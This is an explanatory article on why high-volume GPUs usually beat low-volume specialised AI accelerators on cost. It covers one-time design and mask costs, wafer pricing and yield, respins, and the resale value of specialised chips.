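# Why mass-market chips usually beat low-volume specialised AI accelerators, and why specialised chips can lose their resale value

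## What are mass-market and specialised AI chips, and how are they made and sold?

An AI chip is a processor for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most of the world's AI computing power comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable parallel processors that Nvidia, AMD and others sell in large numbers for graphics, science and AI. The main alternative is the specialised accelerator, also called an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which performs a narrow set of calculations.

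A chip built for one task can do it faster than a GPU and with less power, because none of its area or energy goes to circuitry for other tasks. Most buyers still choose GPUs. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that AI papers cite, and Nvidia's products make up about 91 percent of its projected total for 2026. The count leans towards open research, since the largest AI companies seldom disclose their hardware, but it gives a fair idea of what ordinary users choose.

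Mass-market chips usually beat low-volume specialised AI accelerators largely because of cost. The owner of a new chip design pays large one-time costs, called non-recurring engineering (NRE) costs, whether the factory makes a thousand chips or ten million. The hardware's resale value also matters. Both depend on how companies make and sell chips.

### From a design to a server

Google designs the architecture of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a specialised AI accelerator. Its engineers decide which arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them, and how data moves between the two. Broadcom, an American chip designer, turns that architecture into a physical layout and places the manufacturing orders, according to *Methodology*, the documentation for the research institute Epoch AI's chip-sales database. Nvidia does all of this work itself for its own chips. Neither Google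 nor Nvidia owns a chip factory, so both rely on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For nearly all leading AI chips, the foundry is TSMC of Taiwan.

The designer hands the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry then prepares a mask set, the stencils used to print the design onto silicon layer by layer. A mask set works for only one design, so it is a large one-time cost. Before tape-out, the designer also chooses a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as 7 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area.

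Factories print the chip on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across that each hold many copies of it. Each copy is called a die. The largest AI dies are roughly 800 square millimetres. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it could hold at most 88 dies of that size, and in practice it holds fewer because square dies do not fill a round disc. Some dies will have defects, so technicians test them. The share that work is called the yield.

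The first wafers often reveal mistakes in the design as well as defects in the silicon. The engineers then correct the layout, replace some of the masks and try again, a cycle the industry calls a spin. *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, recounts that Intel first powered on its Ice Lake server processor in December 2018 and launched it in April 2021, after many spins. SemiAnalysis presents this as a case of poor checking at Intel, so it is closer to a bad outcome than a normal one, but a designer on a small budget has to allow for such a delay.

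To become an AI chip, a working die must be packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive kind of memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC mounts the die and several stacks of HBM side by side on a thin slice of silicon wiring, using a process called CoWoS, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes. The foundry makes the dies roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before, according to the estimates in Epoch AI's supply model. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro, or the cloud companies themselves, then build the packaged chips into servers. In one breakdown, a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost about 38 percent more than the GPUs alone.

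The logic die is the only part of an AI chip that differs fundamentally from one design to another, and it makes up a small share of component costs. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025 the four big American designers spent 13 percent of their component budgets on logic dies, 63 percent on memory and 15 percent on packaging. A designer who needs HBM therefore cannot save much on production through a better die design, but can save on the seller's margin. Epoch AI puts the production cost of Nvidia's B200 at about $6,400, while Nvidia's chief executive gave its price as $30,000 to $40,000. The difference covers Nvidia's design work, software and profit, and a company that commissions its own chip hopes to keep some of it.

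Small designers also have to wait for supplies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the advanced logic dies. A newcomer whose design depends on HBM may therefore find memory harder to obtain than wafers.

### What programmability costs

A central processing unit (CPU), the main processor of an ordinary computer, has a modest number of powerful cores and runs any program. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. It is still programmable, so for each piece of work it fetches and schedules instructions and moves intermediate results between its arithmetic units and its memory. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a survey by Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), reports that memory traffic often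 accounts for most of the energy a GPU uses.

The designer of a specialised accelerator can fix in advance how data moves through the chip. Many AI accelerators contain a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which each unit passes its numbers to its neighbour, so the chip fetches a number from memory once and uses it many times. The designer can also leave out circuits the task never needs and use the space for memory close to the arithmetic.

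The gain can disappear when the task changes. If a new AI model includes an operation that the chip does not support, such as a new variant of attention (the step in which a language model relates words to one another), the system has to send that operation to another processor and fetch the result back, which can cancel the gain. The chip can also run a supported task inefficiently. Requests to a language model vary in length, and Xu and colleagues point out that a system that prepares its programs for fixed sizes must either pad short requests to the longest length or keep several versions of the program ready.

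Chips range from general-purpose to single-purpose. CPUs are the most general, followed by GPUs and then TPUs, which handle the tensor operations (arithmetic on large grids of numbers) that nearly all neural networks share. Programmers can still load new models onto a TPU. Some chips are more specialised and are designed mainly to serve language models. The HC1, from the start-up Taalas, is narrower still because it has one particular language model built into its circuitry. According to ForkLog, users can adjust that model by adding small sets of extra weights. Switching to a different model requires a new chip, which Taalas estimates it can ship about two months after receiving the model. Bitcoin mining machines are the most specialised, since their chips can only compute SHA-256, a hash function that uses a fixed procedure to scramble any input into a string of digits.

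The word "ASIC" covers both the TPU and the mining chip, which causes much confusion. *AI ASICs Explained*, published by the mining trade site Hashrate Index, notes that "ASIC versus GPU" means one thing in mining and another in AI. For an owner, the practical difference is redeployability, or how easily the hardware can go to another use or another kind of buyer. A mining chip can only go to another miner, whereas a TPU can switch from translation to image generation.

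### Specialised does not mean scarce

Specialisation concerns what a chip can compute, while volume is how many copies of one design the foundry makes. A specialised chip can be made in large numbers, though people often assume otherwise, and for much of the history of computing they had some reason to. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how economies of scale long favoured general-purpose chips, until demand for AI grew large enough to support specialised ones.

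The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* add up to about 2.7 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs, about 1.45 million of Google's TPU v5e, and about 325,000 of AMD's MI300X in 2024. So a specialised chip outshipped a leading general-purpose GPU by more than four to one. A short production run raises the design cost per chip even for a programmable GPU, and Google could spread the v5e's design costs over far more units than AMD could for the MI300X.

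Other specialised chips are made in much smaller numbers. According to Epoch AI, Meta and Microsoft make far fewer of their own AI chips than Google and Amazon do. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that OpenAI's first custom chip only began shipping in 2026. A run of a few hundred wafers is smaller still. With dies of 800 square millimetres, 300 wafers would yield at most about 26,000 chips, before any losses.

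These counts are rough, especially for chips that aren't sold on the open market. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million after switching to Amazon's own disclosures (Epoch AI, *Changelog*).

Unit counts are a poor guide to computing power, because newer chips do far more work than older ones. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3. According to the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by designer, about 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025, divided as follows.

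| Designer | Type of chip | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPU | 2.96 million | 65.5% |
| Google | TPU (specialised) | 976,000 | about 22% |
| AMD | GPU | 226,000 | about 5% |
| Amazon | Trainium (specialised) | 221,000 | about 5% |
| Huawei | Ascend (specialised) | 132,000 | about 3% |

GPUs thus supplied about 70 percent of the new capacity. Their share of the accumulated stock looks similar. Nvidia accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five designers had shipped by late 2025, but for over 66 percent of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, or around a fifth of the world total.

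Google's volumes have since grown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and double the computing power shipped in the previous quarter. But the whole market has grown too, with new capacity doubling about every nine months. If that pace continued after late 2025, total shipments reached about 9 million H100-equivalents in that quarter, and the TPU's share was again about 22 percent. This share is an extrapolation, and a single strong quarter could mislead in either direction, but these figures give no sign that specialised chips are either displacing GPUs or disappearing.

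The measure is based on specifications, and a buyer may get more useful work from one chip than from another with the same rating. The two can differ in amount of memory, memory speed and software reliability.

### Selling, renting and reselling

Nvidia's GPUs are merchant chips, which anyone may buy, export rules permitting. A captive chip serves only the company that commissioned it. Google's TPU was captive for most of its history. Google used it to run its own services and rented out time on it through its cloud business, but did not sell it. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reports that Google has now begun to sell complete systems to outside customers, and that the AI company Anthropic wants at least a million TPUs. A customer who rents never has a used chip to dispose of, so the loss in value falls on the owner, and most owners are large cloud companies.

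Prices for merchant and captive chips are not directly comparable. Epoch AI lists the B200 at $37,000 and the TPU v7 at roughly $12,000, although the two have similar ratings in H100-equivalents. The B200 figure is what customers pay Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the TPU figure is what Google pays its suppliers, so it leaves out Google's own spending on architecture and software. The real saving is therefore smaller than the price gap, by an amount that depends on how many TPUs that spending is spread across.

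A careful buyer compares total cost of ownership, which is the cost of buying, powering, cooling and housing the hardware over its life. Electricity costs much less than the chip itself. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and the surrounding equipment roughly doubles that, so a chip running all year uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1,400 a year, or $5,600 over four years, against a purchase price of $37,000 for a B200. A rival that did the same work on half the power would save its owner $2,800 over those four years, so a specialised chip has to win mainly by doing more work per dollar of hardware. Efficiency is worth more where the grid connection limits expansion, because it lets the owner install more chips.

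Specialised chips apparently cut the cost of running AI models by 50 to 67 percent for the largest cloud companies, according to Hashrate Index. But according to the same article, these companies move only mature, steady tasks to specialised chips and keep GPUs for training and new kinds of work.

Reselling a chip on the secondary market, the market in used hardware, also lowers the cost of owning it. Leading AI chips are used to train frontier models for only a few years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. *AI Chip Lifespans*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports Nvidia's response to worries about short lifespans, which is that older chips find new buyers who use them to run trained models or for scientific computing. It accepts this logic in principle but is not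 convinced that the resale market can justify the long lifespans companies use in their accounts. Nvidia's argument also depends on GPUs having many uses, so a more specialised chip has fewer such buyers.

A specialised chip made in a short run rarely beats commodity GPUs on total cost, even where it beats them on speed and power. The TPU is not a counterexample, because it is made in large volume, which can overcome the cost disadvantage. A separate risk is that a specialised chip will lose most of its resale value if the market for its one task shifts. Large volume doesn't reduce this risk. Manufacturers made Bitcoin mining machines in great numbers, but every machine depended on the same single use.

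## Which costs must be paid once for every new chip design?

A company that commissions its own AI accelerator pays most of the one-time costs before it has a working chip, and much of that money goes to engineers' time. The mask set gets the most attention but usually costs less, while the software that makes the chip usable can cost more than the circuit design. Estimates of the total range from $35 million to $725 million, partly because the chips differ and partly because the estimators include different costs.

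### Designing and checking the circuits

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip project into thirteen stages. Architects first simulate many possible arrangements of the chip and then choose one. Engineers then write the logic design as code that specifies what every circuit does on each tick of the chip's clock. In most modern chips only about 20 to 30 percent of that code is new. The rest comes from earlier designs or from licensed circuit blocks, such as Arm's processor cores and Synopsys's memory controllers.

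Licensing a block costs a fraction of what a company would spend on a team to design and test its own, because the seller spreads the development cost over many customers. The company must pay the full cost of designing the new part itself, and in a specialised accelerator the new part is the reason for making the chip. Established firms can also reuse blocks they already own. *NoP Generator* (Zhang and Shen, 2026), a cost model for chips built from several dies, assumes that half of the design cost, excluding masks, goes to reusable blocks and half to the particular die. If that is roughly right, a firm that already has all the reusable blocks it needs pays about half as much to design a new die as a firm that has none.

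Verification means checking that a chip design works as intended before it is manufactured. Engineers simulate the chip, feed it millions of random but valid inputs and compare the results with a reference model. For the most critical circuits they also use mathematical proof. One full round of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of processor core-hours. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70 percent of a project's total effort, and *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs processors, puts it at over half of spending. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) gives a lower estimate for a large 2 nm chip, about $154 million or 21 percent of the design cost, as Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. However, IBS includes a very large bill for software, and without it verification's share rises to 37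 percent.

Physical layout comes next. Design software translates the code into logic gates, places the gates on the die and routes the wires between them. Engineers then check that signals arrive on time, that the chip stays within its power budget and that the layout meets the foundry's rules. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell nearly all of this software. Licence fees are mostly confidential, so public estimates tend to include them in the total without listing them separately.

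According to *Design Conductor*, a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months even with hundreds of engineers. At an assumed $300,000 per engineer per year, a reasonable figure for chip engineers, a team of 200 would cost $120 million over two years. But OpenAI and Broadcom took only nine months from initial design to tape-out, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*.

### Packages, test wafers and software

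An accelerator with high-bandwidth memory also needs its own package and silicon wiring. *Mozart* (2025), another study of chips built from several dies, counts the design and prototyping of both as one-time costs, along with the hardware for testing the finished product. Public estimates rarely list the package cost separately.

Test wafers are cheap by comparison. *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (TrendForce, 2025) reports a price of $30,000 per 2 nm wafer, at which a standard lot of 25 would cost $750,000. The delay is a bigger burden than the price, because wafers spend three to four months in the factory.

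Estimators differ most on software. A new accelerator needs drivers, a compiler that turns AI models into instructions for the chip, and libraries of tuned routines. IBS puts software at about $314 million, more than twice its figure for verification. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a widely used type of cost model, also counts software as a one-time cost, whereas Zhang and Shen leave it out because they are comparing ways to divide up the silicon. Treating software as a one-time cost understates it, because developers must keep adapting it to new AI models for as long as the chip is in use.

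### Why mask sets became so expensive

Each mask in a set is a plate about 15 centimetres square that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* put the cost of a full set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for nodes from 90 to 45 nm, and projected that it would approach $40 million at 3 nm. More recent figures appear in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes a cheap 28 nm AI chip, *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and *A single stack of glass plates for one advanced chip design* (Rojas, 2026).

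| Process node | Estimated price of one mask set | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 45 nm | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | SemiAnalysis |
| 28 nm | Over $1 million | SemiAnalysis |
| 28 nm | $2 million to $3 million | *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* |
| 7 nm | Over $10 million | SemiAnalysis |
| 5 nm | About $30 million | Liu and colleagues |
| 3 nm | $20 million to $30 million | Rojas |
| 3 nm | Towards $40 million | SemiAnalysis |

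Public estimates of mask set costs mostly stop at 3 nm. Wong and colleagues wrote when 2 nm chips were already on the way, but they say only that an advanced set costs tens of millions of dollars. A 2 nm set probably costs at least as much as a 3 nm one.

One reason for the rise is that chips came to need more masks. Factories long printed chips with 193 nm ultraviolet light, which can print features as small as about 40 nm in a single exposure. To print finer features, they had to split the pattern of one layer across two, three or four masks and print them in turn. Aki Fujimura, head of the mask-software firm D2S, recalls in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some designs needed over 100 masks before extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light came into use around the 7 nm generation.

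EUV light has a much shorter wavelength, so one EUV mask can replace three or four older masks. Liu and colleagues estimate that an EUV mask costs five to eight times as much as an older one, so the total mask cost for that layer rises by 25 to 170 percent. In return, the factory saves processing steps on every wafer. Because these savings grow with the number of wafers, a customer ordering a hundred thousand wafers benefits far more than one ordering three hundred, who mostly just bears the higher mask cost.

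EUV masks cost more because they reflect light instead of letting it through, which requires special materials. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics adds that they need dedicated inspection machines, whose cost is spread over few masks. Tighter tolerances also lead to more rejected plates and more repairs.

Finer patterns also take longer to write. A mask writer draws the pattern on a sensitive coating with electron beams, and software adds many small correction shapes so that the final image prints properly. Coatings that allow fast writing don't reproduce the smallest of these shapes well, so mask makers use slower coatings or go over the plate more than once. Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market* reports that respondents to an industry survey ranked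 mask writing as the top priority for leading-edge investment in 2026. Progler says many customers now worry more about how quickly masks arrive than about what they cost.

The estimates in the table are hard to reconcile. The 5 nm figure equals the top of Rojas's range for 3 nm, and Rojas's mask prices do not obviously add up to the total given for a set. Rojas prices an EUV mask at $300,000 to $500,000 and puts a set at 60 to 100 masks. TSMC's main 3 nm process has 19 EUV layers, according to Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*. If the other masks cost a fifth to an eighth as much, the set comes to between $7 million and $18 million, which is lower than Rojas's total. Spare masks, correction software and the supplier's margin may explain some of the difference. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, cites a range close to the lower sum, $10 million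 to $20 million, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*. About $20 million, give or take a factor of two, seems a sensible planning figure for 3 nm.

The cost of a mask set also depends on the age of the node. Progler says a 45 nm set cost over $1 million when that node was new and costs far less today, and he expects EUV masks to get cheaper in the same way. That would explain why SemiAnalysis gives a lower figure for 45 nm.

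High-volume producers face an additional mask cost because EUV masks wear out and need replacing. Short runs end before this happens. Rojas cites a protective film for EUV masks that lasts about 20,000 wafers, so a run of 300 wafers would use 1.5 percent of its life.

### The dispute over the total

Levinson reports that a colleague described the mask set for a complex logic chip as "just a tax" on a design that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. SemiAnalysis thinks design costs are much lower than the industry's best-known charts suggest. It rejects a chart that it attributes to IDC and McKinsey, and says it has worked with several start-ups that made 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023), an academic proposal for a language-model chip, gives an even lower figure.

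| Source | Node | One-time cost | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chiplet Cloud* | 7 nm | About $35 million | Masks, design tools, licences, a simple package, server design and labour |
| SemiAnalysis | 7 nm | $50 million to $75 million | Start-ups' spending on software, design and tape-out |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 nm | $184 million | A proposed system of 16 different dies |
| *Design Conductor* | Leading edge | Well over $400 million | Bringing a new design to market |
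| IBS, reported by Shilov | 2 nm | $725 million | A large chip developed from scratch, with software |

Shilov says few companies would pay the IBS figure for one chip, because IBS assumes a fairly large design by a company that owns no circuit blocks and develops everything itself. Start-ups license whatever they can and usually build smaller chips, while large firms already have blocks and working code. IBS also leaves out savings from AI-assisted design tools.

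Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* suggests instead that the $725 million probably covers a platform of several chips, and notes that Apple made nine products on TSMC's 3 nm processes. Spread over nine chips, $725 million is about $80 million each, not far above what SemiAnalysis reports for start-ups at 7 nm. But this reading is a guess about what IBS meant, and it is hard to reconcile with Shilov's account of a single large chip.

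Later reports disagree about what the number measures. In June 2025 the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times* published it without the assumptions behind it, and TrendForce repeated it as the cost of developing one 2 nm chip. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) described it as the cost of taking the 2 nm process itself from research to mass production. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, gave it as the price of a factory, but SemiMedia (2023) reports that IBS's own estimate for a 2 nm factory is about $28 billion.

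SemiAnalysis has the more direct evidence because it worked with the companies concerned, but its figures are from 2022 and cover 7 nm chips. In 2026, Wong and colleagues, who also write for SemiAnalysis, put the cost of a new design at hundreds of millions of dollars. A newcomer could perhaps still produce a modest 7 nm accelerator for under $100 million, but would probably spend a few hundred million on a competitive one at 3 nm or 2 nm. The mask set would be roughly 13 to 20 percent of the smaller budget and well under 10 percent of the larger.

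Wang (2026), in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*, compares the two processes at the same stage and finds much faster growth at 2 nm. This is decent evidence that rising design costs have not stopped companies from designing for the newest node. It doesn't show that small firms can afford to do so, because one large customer can account for many tape-outs, and TSMC's first 3 nm process is a low baseline for comparison.

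### How a foundry and a designer tune a process

Circuit blocks designed for that first 3 nm process, N3B, did not work on its replacement, N3E, so their owners had to lay them out again. According to Patel and Ahmad, N3B used about 25 EUV layers, yielded poorly and attracted hardly anyone except Apple. TSMC therefore developed N3E, with slightly wider spacing between some of the wires and only 19 EUV layers. It also went back to the larger memory cell size used at 5 nm, because the smaller cell was hard to make reliably.

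The foundry begins this tuning long before any customer sends a design. *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Engineers choose the wafer's light-sensitive coating and the chemistry that etches the pattern into the wafer. They print test patterns, measure how far the results differ from the intended shapes, and build a software model that distorts the shapes on the mask to compensate. Each step depends on the one before it, and the engineers usually need several rounds of corrections and new masks before the test wafers give any useful signal about yield. A full process has around 100 layers.

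The foundry then writes the results into a design kit, which holds the spacing rules, electrical models and a library of standard circuits. Customers can't use a working process without a kit that the main design programs support (All About Industries, *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*). The designer lays out the chip to the kit's rules and often makes a small test chip before the full one. If a wire pattern prints badly, the designer can space the wires further apart or the foundry can adjust the process.

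Memory is usually the first serious test of a new manufacturing process, because a memory array packs together millions of copies of the same tiny circuit. Each cell has an address, so engineers can locate failures exactly. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) says that Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, has made working 2 nm transistors but is having trouble combining them into working memory cells. Sims reports that TSMC's yields on 2 nm test memory had passed 90 percent by June 2025. A large AI die would have a lower yield because it is much larger and contains many other circuits besides memory. Foundries almost never publish yields for real products.

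Once production starts, engineers test every die and map the failures across the wafer. Failures clustered near the edge might point to a problem with one machine, while failures at the same spot on every die suggest a weakness in the layout. The engineers cut open some of the faulty dies, examine them under an electron microscope, change a process step or a mask, and see whether the next wafers improve. Since a wafer takes three or four months to make, a customer who orders steadily for two years gets six to eight rounds of testing and correction. A customer who orders only 300 wafers may have all of them in production before the first test results come back.

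Small customers benefit from what a foundry learns by making other customers' chips. When the foundry removes a source of dust or makes a machine run more consistently, yields rise for everyone using that process. A start-up that adopts the process two years later gets these improvements without paying for the early failures. It gets much less help with weaknesses in its own layout, because other customers' wafers won't reveal them.

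Large customers can also get a foundry to change its manufacturing process for them. TSMC's 5 nm family includes standard variants for cars (N5A) and high-performance chips (N4X). Zhang and Shen list Nvidia's H100 under a process called 4N, which Nvidia describes as customised for its products, and its GB200 under 4NP. A foundry will do this work if the customer's orders cover the cost. An order of 300 wafers at $30,000 each brings in $9 million, which would cover only a small part of the cost of adjusting and requalifying a leading-edge process, so a small customer takes a standard variant.

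The foundry's own investment is far larger than any design budget, but TSMC recovers it through the wafer price, so a customer who buys few wafers pays a small part of it. IBS estimates that a factory making 50,000 wafers a month would cost $28 billion. If it ran full for five years, it would make 3 million wafers, at a cost of about $9,300 each for the building and machines. A short run is expensive because it has fewer chips over which to spread the costs of its own design: verification, layout, masks, package, test programs and software.

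### Respins, and what a delay costs

A design can pass every simulation and still fail once it is fabricated. The first version rarely goes into production, according to Wong and colleagues, so a sensible budget includes at least one respin, in which the design is revised and fabricated again.

Intel first powered on its Sapphire Rapids server processor in June 2020 and planned to launch it in late 2021. By mid-2022 it had reached its twelfth version, and Igor's Lab reported almost 500 entries in the internal list of problems. In Intel's version names, a new letter usually means changes down to the transistors, while a new number means changes to the wiring only, which need fewer masks. Sapphire Rapids went from A0 to E5, with five major versions and seven smaller ones. Intel launched it on 10 January 2023 after four delays (Data Center Knowledge, *Intel Launches Sapphire Rapids After 4 Delays*,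 2023). A few months later, Intel paused shipments of some models because of another bug (AleksandarK, *Intel Pauses Some Sapphire Rapids Xeon Shipments Amid Hardware Bug*).

SemiAnalysis blames Intel's verification methods and says that Nvidia often goes from first silicon to product in less than a year. The kind of chip probably matters too. Zhang and Shen's inventory of major circuit blocks lists nine types in Sapphire Rapids, including four kinds of special-purpose accelerator, and five in Nvidia's GA100 GPU, which consists mostly of one processing unit repeated 128 times. A typical AI accelerator is closer to the GPU, so its designers have fewer interactions to check, and twelve versions would be very unusual.

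Intel could afford the masks even for Sapphire Rapids, which went through twelve versions. Twelve complete sets at $10 million each would have cost $120 million, and the actual cost was surely lower because the smaller revisions reused most of their masks. SemiAnalysis considers this a minor expense at Intel's volumes. The delay hurt Intel more, because competitors were selling newer chips while it was still correcting its own.

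For a start-up, delay makes up an even larger share of the cost of a respin. A start-up with $60 million for a 7 nm chip might spend $10 million on masks and the remaining $50 million over 25 months, or $2 million a month. A six-month respin, most of it spent waiting for new wafers, would then cost another $12 million in staff and overheads. The replacement masks would cost less than a full set, perhaps a few million dollars.

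A delay also lowers the chip's value. If competing chips double their performance per dollar every two years, a six-month delay cuts what a buyer should pay for the same chip by about 16 percent, and a one-year delay by 29 percent. Intel could keep selling its previous processor in the meantime, but a start-up with one product has no sales and must raise the extra money from investors who have just learned that the first chip did not work. According to SemiAnalysis, delays of this kind have already ended chip projects at Meta and Microsoft, which had far more money than a start-up to cover a delay.

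## What does a chip cost when only a few hundred wafers are made?

The cost of a chip has two parts. The buyer pays the recurring cost, for silicon, memory and packaging, again for every copy, and each copy must also bear a share of the one-time costs:

unit cost = recurring cost per chip + (one-time costs ÷ number of good chips)

If a large AI chip has one-time costs of $100 million, spreading them over a run of 300 wafers adds about $11,600 to the cost of each chip, while the silicon costs about $700. With a run of 30,000 wafers, the one-time costs fall to $116 per chip. The short-run chip can still cost less than a GPU, because Nvidia sells its GPUs for several times what they cost to make.

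### From wafers to good dies

A common approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer of diameter *d*, when each die has area *S*:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

A 300 mm wafer has enough area for at most 88 dies of 800 mm² each. About 24 of those are lost at the edge, which leaves 64.

Some of those 64 will have defects. The simplest yield formula assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die:

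yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 8 square centimetres has 0.8 defects on average. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is exp(−0.8), or about 45 percent, which is 29 per wafer. Real defects tend to cluster, so more dies are defect-free than this formula predicts.

If the wafer costs $20,000, each good die costs about $700. SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* has a similar example, in which a $17,000 wafer yields 30 defect-free dies at $567 each.

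A run of 300 wafers yields about 8,600 good dies for $6 million of silicon. One-time costs of $100 million are a modest assumption for an advanced chip, since *Mozart* reports that 5 nm designs now often exceed that. They add about $11,600 to the cost of each die. If the one-time costs are $500 million, they add about $58,000 per die in the 300-wafer run and $580 per die in a run of 30,000 wafers.

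At $20,000 per wafer, one-time costs of $100 million equal the cost of 5,000 wafers, and one-time costs of $500 million equal the cost of 25,000. Below those volumes, a designer saves more by cutting the one-time costs by a given percentage than by cutting the wafer price by the same percentage.

### The estimate that short-run wafers cost 18 times more

In *DCRA* (2023), a proposal for a chip that processes large graphs, Orenes-Vera, Tureci and colleagues report that a wafer costs 18 times more in a run of 100 than in a run of 100,000. They use this figure to argue for designing one die that can be used in many products.

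The number comes from a single slide in Jones (2020), *Economics in the 3D Era*. Scotten Jones ran IC Knowledge, a firm that models chip-manufacturing costs. He took the cost of processing a wafer in a new Taiwanese factory, added an equal share of the mask set's cost, and compared the per-wafer totals for the two run lengths. At 7 nm, where a mask set costs $10.5 million, the ratio is 18.05. Masks are much cheaper at older nodes, so the ratio is 5 at 28 nm, 2 at 90 nm and 1.4 at 250 nm.

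The 7 nm ratio implies a processing cost of about $6,000 per wafer. The masks add $105,000 to each wafer in a run of 100 and $105 in a run of 100,000.

The $6,000 is the factory's own cost, and customers pay more. CSET estimated the 2020 sale price of a 7 nm wafer at $9,346. At that price the ratio falls to about 12, because the same mask cost is added to a higher wafer price. The ratio would be about 11 with a $20 million mask set and a $20,000 wafer, which are fair guesses for 3 nm in 2025.

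The 18-times figure is sound for mask costs, but it greatly understates the disadvantage of a new design because it leaves out design costs. In the SemiWiki article accompanying the slides, Jones writes that spreading the design cost is "even worse" and concludes that only high-volume products can absorb both costs. With all $100 million of one-time costs included and wafers at $20,000 each, a wafer in a run of 100 costs 49 times as much as one in a run of 100,000.

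Few companies choose between 100 wafers and 100,000, so a threshold is more useful. Jones (2018) put it at more than 10,000 exposures per mask for 5 nm products. A $20 million mask set would cost $2,000 per wafer over 10,000 wafers, a tenth of a $20,000 wafer price. Over 300 wafers, it would cost about $67,000 per wafer.

### What wafers cost now

TSMC does not publish its prices, so every figure is an estimate or a leak. Epoch AI uses a price range for each node to work out how many wafers TSMC shipped in 2024 and 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) reports higher prices from supply-chain sources.

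| Process node | Price per wafer | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | $9,346 | 2020 | CSET |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | 2020 | CSET |
| 5 nm | $16,000 to $19,000 | 2024 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 4 nm | $16,000 to $20,000 | 2024 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 3 nm | $17,000 to $22,000 | 2024 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 3 nm | $25,000 to $27,000 | October 2025 | TrendForce |
| 2 nm | About $30,000 | October 2025 | TrendForce |

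The 5 nm price barely changed in five years, so a small designer cannot count on an advanced node getting cheaper with age. Prices have apparently risen since late 2025. TrendForce's sources expected a single-digit percentage rise for 3 nm to 7 nm wafers in 2026, and TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported a further rise at 3 nm in the second half of the year. If both took effect, a 3 nm wafer that cost $20,000 to $26,000 in late 2025 now costs roughly $24,000 to $31,000.

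Prices are likely to rise again in 2027. TSMC plans to raise its baseline prices for advanced nodes by 5 to 10 percent, according to *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026). Customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they first requested would pay another 10 to 15 percent. A company whose small first run sells well would pay that surcharge if it then wanted more chips.

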